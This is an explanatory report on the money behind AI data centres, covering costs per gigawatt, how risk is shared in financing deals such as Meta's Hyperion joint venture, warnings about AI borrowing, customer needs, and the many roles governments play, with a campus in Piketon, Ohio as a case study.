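# Trillion-dollar investment in AI data centres: governments as stakeholders, security and oversight

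## What an AI data centre is, what it costs and who pays

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses specialised chips for training and running artificial intelligence models, along with the power and cooling equipment those chips need. It uses far more electricity per cabinet of machines, and costs far more to equip, than the ordinary data centres that have stored files and hosted websites for decades. By October 2026, five American technology companies had signed commitments for more than $3 trillion of future spending, much of it on AI data centres. Their own income no longer covers the cost, so lenders now supply part of the money. Governments are also involved because they control permits and much of the electricity system, and because several now treat large stocks of AI chips as a matter of national power.

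Compute is the computing capacity available for AI work. People measure it in chips, arithmetic operations or electrical power, and usually in power for whole sites. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). Training is the long calculation that produces a model. The result is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

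### From the chip to the grid

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Technicians mount them in racks, steel cabinets about the size of a wardrobe. One current rack from the chip company Nvidia, the GB300 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and draws roughly 142 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 for a rack of conventional servers. Moving air cannot carry away that much heat, so engineers pipe liquid directly to the chips. Rows of racks fill a hall, and fast data links join them so that thousands of GPUs can work on a single calculation. The cooling plant and one or more substations stand outside the halls. The substations take electricity from high-voltage transmission lines and reduce it to a voltage the site can use.

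*Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper by the Columbia Business School finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), calculates how much computing a typical 200 MW training campus can hold. It assumes that the site draws 1.2 watts in total for every watt that reaches the computers. That leaves about 167 MW for computing, enough for some 1,170 of the Nvidia racks, or about 84,000 GPUs. Running continuously, the campus would use as much electricity in a year as 170,000 average American households.

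The grid connection is often the slowest part, because permits, transmission access and new lines can take several years. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that drew on research OpenAI helped to fund, said the American power sector had practically no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centres needed a new gigawatt of generation. It cited Meta's site in Richland Parish, Louisiana, which is close to the 500-kilovolt backbone of the south-eastern grid. Some companies, including Meta and xAI, have also turned to their own gas plants.

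Training and inference make different demands on a site. A training run is a very large batch job with no users waiting for responses, so the campus can be far from any city, wherever power is cheap and plentiful, but it needs a great many tightly linked chips in one place. Inference serves people in real time, which is why Van Nieuwerburgh, in a March 2026 draft, places it near population centres and existing network hubs. The distinction is probably less sharp than this suggests. An AI agent that works for hours on a programming task loses nothing if each message takes a few hundredths of a second longer, and an operator can switch many of the same chips between training and inference.

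### What a campus costs

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the 200 MW campus costs about $8.2 billion. Computing equipment accounts for $5.6 billion, the buildings with their cooling and electrical systems for $2.2 billion, and extra power infrastructure such as substations and line upgrades for $0.4 billion. The computing figure can be roughly reconstructed from 1,170 racks at $4 million each, which come to $4.7 billion and leave about $0.9 billion for the rest of the computing system. In March he had reached the same $5.6 billion differently, by assuming that 70 per cent of the site's 200 MW was GPU capacity, at $40 million per megawatt. Both calculations are his own, so their agreement is a better check on his arithmetic than on the prices he assumed.

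Five such campuses make a gigawatt, which gives about $41 billion per GW. Comparing a project's announced cost with this figure helps show whether the chips are included. The March draft listed Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana as 2 GW for around $30 billion, or $15 billion per GW. In the model, buildings and power alone cost $13 billion per GW, so the Hyperion figure very likely leaves out most of the computing equipment. Hardware makes up two-thirds of the modelled cost, so the $41 billion figure will also change with chip prices.

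Cost estimates for the whole country are less certain than those for one campus. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that developers will complete 183 GW of new capacity in the United States by 2032, against about 57 GW installed today, and a further 118 GW later. At $41 billion per GW, the first 183 GW would cost $7.5 trillion. His total for 2025–2032 is $10.3 trillion, and most of the difference is spending during that period on campuses that open after 2032. The total is equal to an average of 3.63 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year. In March he estimated $8.2 trillion, or 2.8 per cent of GDP, for a simpler scenario in which developers built 200 GW and had no other projects under way.

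By his figures, no earlier American infrastructure boom took so large a share. The electrification number below comes from the March draft, and the others come from the September version.

| Investment boom | Years | Average share of US GDP per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centres (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.63% |
| Railways | 1870–1890 | 2.24% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | from the 1950s | a little over 1% |
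| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 1.10% |

The ranking is somewhat doubtful. According to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP*, Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings in October that he had assembled the historical figures on different bases, and that the railway figure may be too low because it omits locomotives and rolling stock. The AI projection includes the comparable equipment, mainly GPUs. Without computing equipment, it falls to somewhat under 1.2 per cent of GDP a year, well below the railways and about level with electrification and telecoms. The ranking also compares a forecast for AI with historical figures for the other booms. Even so, most of the AI money buys machines that age much faster than track or cable.

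### Four sums that are easy to confuse

Companies and reporters quote four kinds of figure for the buildout: announced plans, signed commitments, money spent in a year, and forecasts. Figures of different kinds cannot be added together, and comparing them is usually misleading.

Announced plans are the least firm. The best known is Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. President Trump presented it at the White House on January 21, 2025, with a planned investment of $100 billion to start and up to $500 billion in American sites by 2029. In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that the project had not started and that the partners had raised none of the money for the $500 billion budget. In September, OpenAI named five more sites, which brought planned capacity to nearly 7 GW and planned investment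 to over $400 billion across three years. A Stargate project in Argentina, at up to $25 billion, was still only a letter of intent as of May 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh's model includes about 527 GW of planned capacity across the United States, and he expects 227 GW of it, or 43 per cent, never to be completed.

A signed commitment is a contract, and a company that withdraws from one normally has to pay. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of these commitments at the end of October 2026 for Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Alphabet alone had over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier, and Meta had over $800 billion. Leases that have yet to begin make up $1.3 trillion of the total, and other orders make up $1.9 trillion. Some of the leases run for 30 years, so the total is a poor guide to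 spending in any single year, and some of the orders are unrelated to data centres. A similar count in July came to $2.4 trillion, but it left out Oracle, so part of the increase comes from adding that company.

Annual spending figures usually refer to capital expenditure, what a company pays for long-lived assets. For the same five companies, Van Nieuwerburgh gives $97 billion in 2020, more than $400 billion in 2025 and a projected $800 billion or more in 2026. The 2026 figure would be the first to exceed the cash their operations bring in. In July, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) put that year's spending at $745 billion. The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, treats capital expenditure as one of the main indicators of demand for AI infrastructure but warns that its level is hard to interpret. It covers land, buildings, servers and network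 equipment for all purposes, not just AI, and the companies increasingly lease capacity that others have paid to build. Many of today's commitments will be recorded as capital expenditure when they fall due, so adding the $3 trillion to the $800 billion would count some spending twice.

The $10.3 trillion figure is a forecast that rests on assumptions about power, chips and demand over several years. In 2025, CSIS analysts forecast that data centre expansion would take 40–90 GW and about $2 trillion by 2030. In their high scenario, annual investment passed $500 billion only at the end of the decade, but five companies are set to spend more than that in 2026. The CSIS forecast therefore looks too low, although the comparison is rough because the companies' spending is worldwide and partly unrelated to AI. This is not evidence that the $10.3 trillion forecast, which is about five times larger,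 is right.

### The parties to a project

An AI data centre involves up to seven kinds of party, and one organisation may have several roles. At Stargate's first campus, in Abilene, Texas, OpenAI uses the computers and Oracle rents the site. A separate joint venture that includes the developer Crusoe is building the campus, and JPMorgan Chase agreed in May 2025 to lend $2.3 billion.

Hyperscalers are the few companies that run computing sites worldwide at very large scale: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, on most lists, Oracle. They used to own nearly everything they ran, but now they also use leases and joint ventures. Landlords and lenders like them as tenants because rating agencies class their debt as investment grade, meaning they are unlikely to default. Neoclouds are smaller, specialist companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and CoreWeave is the most prominent of them.

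OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Google can draw on a hyperscaler's balance sheet. When Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating, and he judged that they could not have supported borrowing on this scale alone. They get most of their compute through contracts with hyperscalers, so in effect they rely on the hyperscalers' creditworthiness as well as their machines.

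A site developer finds the land, secures the grid connection and puts up the buildings. The developer may be a specialist like Crusoe, an infrastructure fund, or a real estate investment trust (a company that owns property and passes most of the rent on to its shareholders). Often the developer and its backers pay for the buildings and power equipment, while the tenant pays for the chips.

Chip makers and related firms receive the largest share of the money. Nvidia designs the leading GPUs and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, so much of the American buildout depends on factories there. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips. Some suppliers have financial ties to their buyers. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, is to supply OpenAI with up to 6 GW of chips, and OpenAI may acquire 10 per cent of AMD if the two meet agreed milestones.

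The lenders are banks, bond investors and private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banks and the public bond market. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, expected companies to shift from cash flow to debt, with private credit growing fast (*Financing the AI boom*, 2026). In an estimate that Van Nieuwerburgh cites, Morgan Stanley expected outside investors and lenders to supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion that hyperscalers would need for additional compute over 2025–2028.

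"Customer" can mean the tenant that pays rent to the owner of a site, or the businesses and individuals that pay for AI services. In the long run, the tenant's rent has to come largely from what those businesses and individuals pay. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that they would have to pay about $3.7 trillion a year by 2032 for investors to earn the return they expect (reported in Schneider, 2026, *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*). OpenAI and Anthropic together take in around $100 billion a year, and revenue would have to grow by roughly 80 per cent every year to reach that amount.

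Governments issue permits for data centres, regulate the grid, grant or refuse tax breaks and decide which countries may buy advanced chips. They also buy AI services. CSIS analysts argued in 2025 that data centres had no trouble attracting private capital, and that federal money should go to nuclear plants, transmission lines and domestic chip factories, which private investors would underfund.

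## Confidence: what lenders and customers need before they commit

The builders of an AI data centre spend billions of dollars before the first customer pays, and they cannot recover much of it if the plan fails. Lenders and customers therefore need confidence, meaning a justified belief that the site will earn back its cost, stay secure and stay politically permitted for as long as their money is committed. A signed lease or a tested defence gives them a reason for that belief, whereas a rising share price shows only that investors are hopeful.

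Any one of these beliefs can prove wrong while the other two hold. A secure, licensed site loses money if its tenant moves to better machines elsewhere. A busy, profitable site may be insecure, since an intruder can copy a customer's model weights without interrupting the chips or the rent. A secure site with good customers can lose its permission if a regulator limits its electricity or a government acts against its customer. *Data Centers*, a set of lecture slides by Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), lists the US government's ban on Anthropic as a contractor, which no landlord could have prevented, among the risks to tenants.

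Customers and investors also need confidence for very different lengths of time. A firm that rents chips by the hour can leave tomorrow, the buyer of those chips needs about five good years, and an investor who lends against the building may wait more than twenty years to be repaid.

### Why sunk money raises the bar

A cost is sunk if the investor cannot recover it by selling the asset. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained why sunk costs make waiting valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that a $41 billion campus will be worth $60 billion if AI demand is strong and $30 billion if it is weak, with even odds. Building now brings an average gain of $4 billion. An investor who waits a year to learn the level of demand, and builds only if it is strong, has an even chance of gaining $19 billion. At 8 per cent interest, that chance is worth about $8.8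 billion today on average. Investors can therefore gain by postponing a project even if building it now would be profitable on average.

Waiting is worth less if rivals use the year to take the best grid connections and customers. If that reduced the good outcome to $50 billion, waiting would be worth about $4.2 billion, and the investor might as well build now. The hyperscalers behave as though they were in this situation.

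Once the data centre is built, its owner faces what economists call the hold-up problem. An owner might need $1.3 billion a year in rent from a campus designed for one tenant, while the next-best tenant would pay only $0.8 billion because the halls suit someone else's machines. When the lease expires, the first tenant could offer $0.9 billion, and the owner would do best to accept. An owner who foresees this will not build without a long contract or some other protection. The tenant is exposed too, because after filling the halls with $28 billion of chips, it cannot easily leave if the landlord or the power company raises the price.

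Governments can do something similar. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain" between host countries and foreign companies, with mines and oilfields as the classic cases. The host offers generous terms to attract the investment. Once the company has sunk its money, the host no longer needs to attract it and can raise taxes or rewrite the licence. For a data centre, the host may be a national government, a state, a county or a utility regulator, and the terms usually cover tax exemptions, electricity prices, water and noise. Van Nieuwerburgh mentions proposed rate increases in Northern Virginia that are partly due to data centre demand.

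A data centre investor is in a better position than a mining company in one respect. The chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, so a host government that imposes worse terms may not get the next $28 billion of equipment. The tenant that owns the current chips can also move them elsewhere. Outside investors in the buildings are more exposed to a change of terms because buildings and substations can't be moved.

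Security matters for a similar reason. A customer can take its business elsewhere after a breach, but it cannot take back a copied file.

### What one gigawatt has to earn

This illustrative example divides Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt into $28 billion of equipment, which must pay for itself in 5 years, and $13 billion of buildings and power infrastructure, which must do so in 20. In this example, investors require a return of 8 per cent a year. The equal annual payment needed to recover a sum C over n years at an interest rate r is C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

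| Assumptions | Equipment, per year | Facility, per year | Total, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips last 5 years, 8% | $7.0 billion | $1.3 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Chips last 5.5 years, 8% | $6.5 billion | $1.3 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Chips last 5 years, 10% | $7.4 billion | $1.5 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Chips last 3 years, 8% | $10.9 billion | $1.3 billion | $12.2 billion |

Electricity, staff and repairs cost extra. At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, a one-gigawatt site running all year would use a little over $0.5 billion of electricity, far less than the capital cost. A site of this size holds about 420,000 of the GPUs described earlier, and each has to bring in roughly $2.26 for every hour of the year. If the chips last only three years, that figure rises to $3.30.

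An idle month costs about $0.7 billion, because the payments continue while the income stops. To make up for it, the site has to earn 9 per cent more in each of the other eleven months. With three-year chips, the same month costs $1 billion.

Chip life matters much more than the interest rate. Two extra percentage points of interest add about $0.6 billion a year, while losing two years of chip life adds $3.9 billion. Yet chip life is the number investors know least about. According to the lecture slides, GPUs have a useful life of four to six years, and hyperscalers have lengthened the period over which they write off their equipment, even as new chips improve quickly. In January 2025, Meta (2025) raised the assumed life of certain servers and network equipment to 5.5 years, which cut its expected depreciation for that year by about $2.9 billion. This accounting estimate does not establish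 what a customer will pay for a five-year-old GPU. In October 2026, demand for compute exceeded supply and prices were rising, which helps older chips keep earning revenue, but that will become harder when supply catches up.

### How the financing moves the risk

If a company borrows in its own name and buys everything, its shareholders carry nearly all the risk. Other arrangements share that risk. Under a lease, the tenant pays for the agreed term, and the owner bears the risk that the building's value afterwards, called the residual value, will be low. A joint venture splits ownership, and so gains and losses, between partners. A separate financing company, often called a special purpose vehicle, owns the site and borrows against it, and its lenders normally have no claim on the sponsor's other assets. Private credit funds often supply the loans, using money from pension funds, insurers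 and wealthy individuals.

Lenders must then decide what to rely on for repayment. *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, describes three types of financing. Corporate credit depends on a company's promise to pay. Project finance depends on the income of one site, ideally from customers who must pay whether or not they use the capacity. Structured finance depends on a portfolio of leases and on the resale or re-leasing value of the equipment.

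Many AI deals mix the three. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (BIS, 2026) describes a common arrangement that the BIS calls "shadow borrowing". A hyperscaler holds a minority stake in a separate company, signs long leases with it and may add guarantees, while private lenders provide the debt. The hyperscaler pays rent over many years instead of a large sum at the start, and most of the debt stays off its balance sheet.

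These structures usually allow more debt. Van Nieuwerburgh cites Morgan Stanley projections that about 40 per cent of the investment hyperscalers need will come from debt, including some $800 billion from private credit funds. But the hyperscalers' own money goes mainly into computing equipment. The debt mainly finances buildings and power, where he expects borrowing to reach 70 to 80 per cent of the value. At 80 per cent, a fall of one-fifth in a building's value wipes out the owners' stake, and the lenders bear any further loss.

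### Meta's Hyperion deal, step by step

Meta began building the Hyperion campus in December 2024 as its sole owner. By September 2025 it was seeking $26 billion of debt for the project. According to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), lenders competed hard to provide the debt because Meta had agreed to a special guarantee.

In October, Meta (2025) announced the joint venture, with 80 per cent to be owned by funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, and 20 per cent by Meta. Meta put in land and half-finished buildings. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. The partners expected the development to cost about $27 billion, including buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure but not chips. Van Nieuwerburgh puts Blue Owl's price for its stake at only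 about $2.5 billion. The rest of the $7 billion was probably borrowed, since Meta said bonds would fund part of what Blue Owl raised.

A separate company, Beignet, issued those $27.3 billion in bonds, due in 2049. The bond manager PIMCO bought nearly $18 billion and BlackRock more than $3 billion, Fortune (2025) reported. Debt came to about 90 per cent of the project's value, compared with a ratio of 25 per cent on Meta's own balance sheet at the end of 2025. The rating agency S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta's own rating.

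Meta will rent the whole campus from 2029 on a four-year lease, which it can extend four times, to 2049. Bisnow, a property news site, notes that leases for hyperscale sites are rarely shorter than ten years. The short lease suits Meta because four years is roughly the life of a generation of equipment, but it would leave bondholders with a 24-year loan and a tenant that could leave after four years of operation.

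The guarantee closes most of that gap. If Meta leaves, the venture sells the property, and Meta pays any shortfall below an agreed minimum price. If the minimum were $20 billion and the property sold for $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion. The parties set the guaranteed amounts so that the venture could repay the bonds. The guarantee has a cap and lasts for the first 16 years of operation, which appears to cover all four dates on which Meta could decline to renew.

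| Event | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Construction is late or over budget | Meta, as developer |
| The chips become outdated | Meta, which supplies them |
| Meta leaves and the campus sells below the minimum | Meta, up to the cap |
| The shortfall exceeds the cap | The venture's owners, then the bondholders |
| Meta cannot pay | The venture's owners, then the bondholders |

The lenders' confidence therefore rested mostly on Meta. The Information reported that S&P's analysts considered the deal itself fairly risky but thought Meta's backing lowered the risk. Even so, the bonds paid 6.58 per cent, about 1.2 percentage points more than Meta's ordinary debt. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the difference adds $5.7 billion of interest over the life of the bonds, which Meta will pay through its rent. The price of the bonds soon jumped by about 10 per cent, so Meta had probably offered a higher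 rate than it needed to.

The arrangement left Meta with less debt on its balance sheet. Accounting rules did not require it to record the later leases, because renewal was not likely enough, or the guarantee, because a payout was not probable. Van Nieuwerburgh objects that one of the two obligations is certain to arise. That is slightly too strong, since Meta could leave and owe nothing if the campus sold well. But if Meta left and the campus sold badly, it would have to pay, which is the case that worries lenders. In his view, the arrangement lets Meta keep the high valuation of a software company while it builds like a utility. Moody's, another rating agency, counted about $970 billion of lease commitments across the hyperscalers, of which $660 billion was not on their balance sheets.

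Meta's auditor, EY, approved keeping the venture off Meta's balance sheet but flagged the decision as requiring especially difficult judgement. Meta has disclosed a maximum exposure of $45.95 billion to the venture. *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column in the finance magazine IFR, questioned how Meta could carry so much risk on an off-balance-sheet deal and argued that other companies could not safely copy it because another auditor might decide differently.

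Meta used the same structure again in July 2026, when it announced a venture with BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas (Meta, 2026). Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* lists the terms: the same 80/20 split, $12.5 billion of debt, a four-year lease with four extensions, and guarantees of about $13 billion that decline over time. A second Meta deal does not show whether another company's auditor would agree.

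Hyperion has meanwhile outgrown its first financing. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* that Meta now plans more than 5 GW and more than $50 billion of investment there, though Blue Owl's part in the expansion was unclear. Chips and related items reportedly bring the total to $250 billion, or about $50 billion per gigawatt, so the $41 billion in the worked example may be low.

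### When there is no Meta behind the loan

Smaller companies have to borrow against weaker collateral. An analyst writing for Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, estimates that specialist compute firms have borrowed about $35 billion directly against GPUs and other assets. If a borrower fails, the lender receives machines that are losing value quickly and may have to sell them when many others are selling the same model.

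The neocloud CoreWeave borrows against contracts with particular customers. Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave* (2026), a newsletter analysis of the company's filed agreements, describes one loan that advances 90 per cent against one class of contract, reportedly with Microsoft, and 75 per cent against another, reportedly with OpenAI. The gap roughly measures how much more lenders trust Microsoft to pay. But even a strong customer owes money only if CoreWeave delivers the capacity, so lenders still bear the risk of a late building or a failed power supply. CoreWeave expected to pay 7 to 7.5 per cent interest on its next loan of this kind.

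Suppliers can reassure lenders by putting their own credit behind a project. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave could not sell, under a $6.3 billion deal that runs through early 2032, and it has since given a guarantee for a site in Ohio. But weak demand for compute would both cut Nvidia's chip sales and trigger payments under these commitments. Some companies would like governments to provide this kind of backing.

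### The warning about AI borrowing

Central banks worry about many such promises falling due at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that trouble in one part of the financial system was now more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives estimates that AI-related bond sales by hyperscalers will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8 per cent of all bonds from investment-grade companies, and that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion.

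In circular financing, companies are one another's investors, suppliers and customers. For example, OpenAI has promised large payments to Oracle, Oracle has committed to buying Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has a partnership with OpenAI. If OpenAI earned less than expected, all three companies would be affected. The opacity of these deals makes the risk harder to judge, because an investor who sees only one contract cannot tell how many others depend on the same customer.

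Hyperion-style guarantees have a related weakness. Meta would have to pay most when data centres were selling for little, probably with AI demand poor, other campuses on the market and Meta's own AI business struggling. Each guarantee may be sound alone, but a general downturn would test them all at once. The BIS lists calls on guarantees as one way for stress to spread, along with trouble refinancing the separate companies and a sudden retreat by private credit funds.

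The Bank said that AI investment had supported global growth, and it did not predict a crash. It said recent market swings had done limited damage elsewhere. Nasdaq companies had lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November before prices partly recovered.

Optimists reply that demand and revenue keep exceeding forecasts. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of combined annual revenue by the end of 2026. By his count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Van Nieuwerburgh's slides set out the practitioners' case before criticising it. Practitioners say that vacancy was at a record low in early 2026 and rents were growing at a record rate. They add that developers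 rarely build without a tenant, and that if one tenant failed, others would want the space.

This is good evidence that someone wants the capacity, but weaker evidence that the investment will be profitable. In the worked example, $100 billion a year would cover the capital cost of only about 12 GW, even if the two companies spent all their revenue on it. Beating a $90 billion forecast is weak evidence that revenue will reach the trillions investors need by 2032. The argument about replacement tenants is also much stronger if one company fails than if demand falls across the industry, because hyperscalers could then retreat to the buildings they own and let their leases lapse.

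### What large customers ask for

A bank, government department or frontier developer that depends on someone else's data centre mainly wants continuous service, confidentiality, a known jurisdiction and a supplier that will stay in business.

The Uptime Institute, an industry body, grades sites by how well they keep running. At a Tier III site, staff can service any component without shutting the site down, and Van Nieuwerburgh calls this the minimum for attracting creditworthy tenants. A Tier IV site also keeps running through a major equipment failure or a grid outage, and banks and government bodies pay extra for it. Small differences in availability matter to these customers, because a promise of 99.9 per cent still permits almost nine hours of outage a year. A developer training a model may need less reliability because it can save its progress and restart, although it still pays for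 idle chips. Insurance cannot fully replace reliability, partly because policies commonly exclude war.

Customers need to believe that outsiders, other tenants and the operator's own staff cannot read the model weights, the training data or what users type in. They can ask for encryption, separate hardware and independent audits, but they can rarely inspect the whole site, so they rely heavily on the operator's word and reputation.

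Jurisdiction determines which governments can demand the data, cut off the supply of chips or close the site, and it depends only partly on where the building is. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require companies under their jurisdiction to hand over data they hold abroad. A European ministry that rents space in Frankfurt from an American hyperscaler therefore has to consider US law as well as German law.

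The supplier's survival is the easiest of the four to check. In February 2026, S&P rated Microsoft AAA and CoreWeave B+, well below investment grade, and several other neoclouds had no public rating. A large customer cannot move its work quickly, because equivalent capacity may not be available anywhere else. Frontier developers spread the risk across suppliers. OpenAI has long-term deals with Microsoft, CoreWeave and Oracle, and Anthropic has them with Amazon and Google.

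Customers and lenders want partly opposite contracts. A customer wants to stop paying when the service fails, and to leave if the supplier looks unstable, but a lender wants the payments to continue regardless. Contracts that favour the customer, as CoreWeave's filed agreements do, leave the supplier and its lenders with the risk of failure, while those that favour the lender can leave the customer paying for capacity it cannot use.

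### Whether weak confidence has slowed investment

Doubts about AI's returns were widespread throughout 2025 and 2026, yet the five largest spenders were on course to double their annual capital expenditure. If the doubts reduced total spending, the effect is too small to see, although nobody can observe what the companies would have spent without them. The theory of waiting offers an explanation for the boom, which is that companies will build despite great uncertainty if they fear losing their place to a rival.

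The terms of borrowing have changed more than the amount. The El Paso bonds carried a higher interest rate than a Meta deal the year before, according to Hindustan Times' *The Price to Finance the AI Data Center Boom Is Rising* (2026). Some of the increase may reflect higher interest rates generally and the large amount of AI debt for sale. Weaker borrowers have had a harder time. CleanSpark, which is developing a site for Meta, had to make big concessions to investors to raise money in September, as The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reported. The same month, Oracle tried to delay payments on a New Mexico campus, telling the developer that events outside its control excused the delay. In October, the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record. Lenders are evidently distinguishing between borrowers, though the industry as a whole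 can still raise enormous sums.

Doubt about whether a project will get permission mostly causes delay. Grid connections take four years on average, and local opposition holds up some projects and may stop others. It is hard to separate lost confidence from obstruction, because a developer that cannot get power cannot go ahead, however confident it is.

Of these factors, security has the least visible effect on investment, which has grown quickly despite known gaps in the protection of AI systems. Van Nieuwerburgh's detailed lists of risks to investors range from chip shortages to quantum computing but do not include sabotage or the theft of model weights. The risk of theft gives lenders little reason to refuse a loan or charge more for it. If someone copies Meta's models from Hyperion, Meta still owes the rent and the bondholders still get their interest. The loss falls on the developer,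 and possibly on the public if the thief misuses the model.

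## The stakes governments hold in a data centre

Governments have a stake in an AI data centre, meaning they stand to gain or lose from what happens to it. They usually stay involved for as long as the site runs, because it draws on the public grid, affects tax revenue and may come to run public services. A lender's involvement, by contrast, ends when the borrower repays the loan.

A stake is different from ownership, which is legal title to the land, buildings, machines or company, and from authority, which is the legal power to permit, change or stop a project. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which issues federal permits for work in wetlands and streams, has authority over many data centres but almost no stake in them, since its budget does not depend on whether a campus makes money. A family living next to a campus has a stake through its electricity bill and the value of its house, but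 owns no part of the site and cannot stop the project.

### Nine roles

As a customer, a government loses the AI services it pays for if the data centre running them fails. In June and July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Such contracts cover the use of models rather than space in a particular building, so officials may not know which data centres they depend on.

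As a landlord, a government earns rent but may get back a half-finished site if the project fails. The US Department of Energy is the landlord of the Ohio campus described below. Governments also supply or allocate power. The board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, approved 150 MW for xAI's site in Memphis in November 2024. A utility that builds lines for such a customer has to find someone else to pay for them if the customer leaves.

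A government that taxes data centres can come to depend on them. Loudoun County in Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centres, gets more than a third of its general revenue from them, much of it from a tax on computer equipment. If operators replaced their machines less often, the county would have less to spend on schools.

A government that issues permits usually decides once, before construction. In November 2026, Ohio regulators approved two gas-fired power plants that will serve only data centres (Zuckerman, 2026, *Ohio approves two large power plants exclusively for data centers*). A government that acts as a regulator sets rules that continue to apply after the site opens. In July 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ordered large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity they sign up for, even if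 they use less, for up to 12 years. After the order, developers' requests to AEP Ohio fell from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW. Many developers had probably been reserving power for sites they might never build.

Governments can also be lenders and shareholders. The state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC) is lending money for the Ohio campus's power supply. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund helped found MGX, one of the partners in Stargate, so the emirate gains if Stargate's campuses do well.

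Finally, a government may have to defend a site with police, intelligence services or air defences, and it takes the blame if they fail. The United Kingdom accepted part of this role in 2024, when it classed data centres as critical national infrastructure.

### The campus in southern Ohio

Nearly all of these roles appear at the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus, in and around a former uranium enrichment plant near Piketon, Ohio. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build, own and operate the campus, and OpenAI has agreed to lease it for 20 years. The companies have not published a total cost, but at the $41 billion per gigawatt estimated earlier, 10 GW would cost about $410 billion, including chips.

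The project began on Department of Energy land, where two cabinet secretaries broke ground in March 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) agreed to lease land to a company affiliated with SB Energy, which promised to help pay for a faster clean-up of the contaminated site. But only two of the 17 data centres SB Energy now plans are on federal property, according to WKKJ's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026).

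Reports have put the campus at both 8 and 10 GW, and its first phase at anything from 800 MW to 5 GW. The companies' statements explain most of the differences. Nvidia (2026) announced that at least 10 GW of new generation would support 8 "IT-GW", meaning 8 GW for the computing equipment.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 10 GW | New generating capacity planned for the campus |
| 8 IT-GW | Computing capacity that OpenAI will lease |
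| 4.25 IT-GW | The part that Nvidia guarantees now |
| 3.75 IT-GW | The part that Nvidia has an option to add |
| 800 MW | The first part to open, in 2028 |

At the same ratio, 4.25 GW of IT load needs about 5.3 GW of generation. That fits the first phase of "around 5 gigawatts of power" reported in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI signs 20-year 10-gigawatt Ohio data center lease backed by Nvidia*. The 800 MW is a construction stage, presumably within the part Nvidia guarantees.

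### A power plant that Washington controls and Japan pays for

The two national governments have the most money at stake in the power supply. In 2025, Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States as part of a tariff deal. Of this, $33.3 billion is for 9.2 GW of gas-fired generation in Pike County.

It is unclear who will own the plant. Heatmap News' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Department of Energy would build and own it, but the department's fact sheet named SoftBank and SB Energy as the builders. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* that Japan and the United States signed in September 2025, the US President selects each Japanese investment on the advice of a committee chaired by the Commerce Secretary. The United States then creates and manages a separate company for it.

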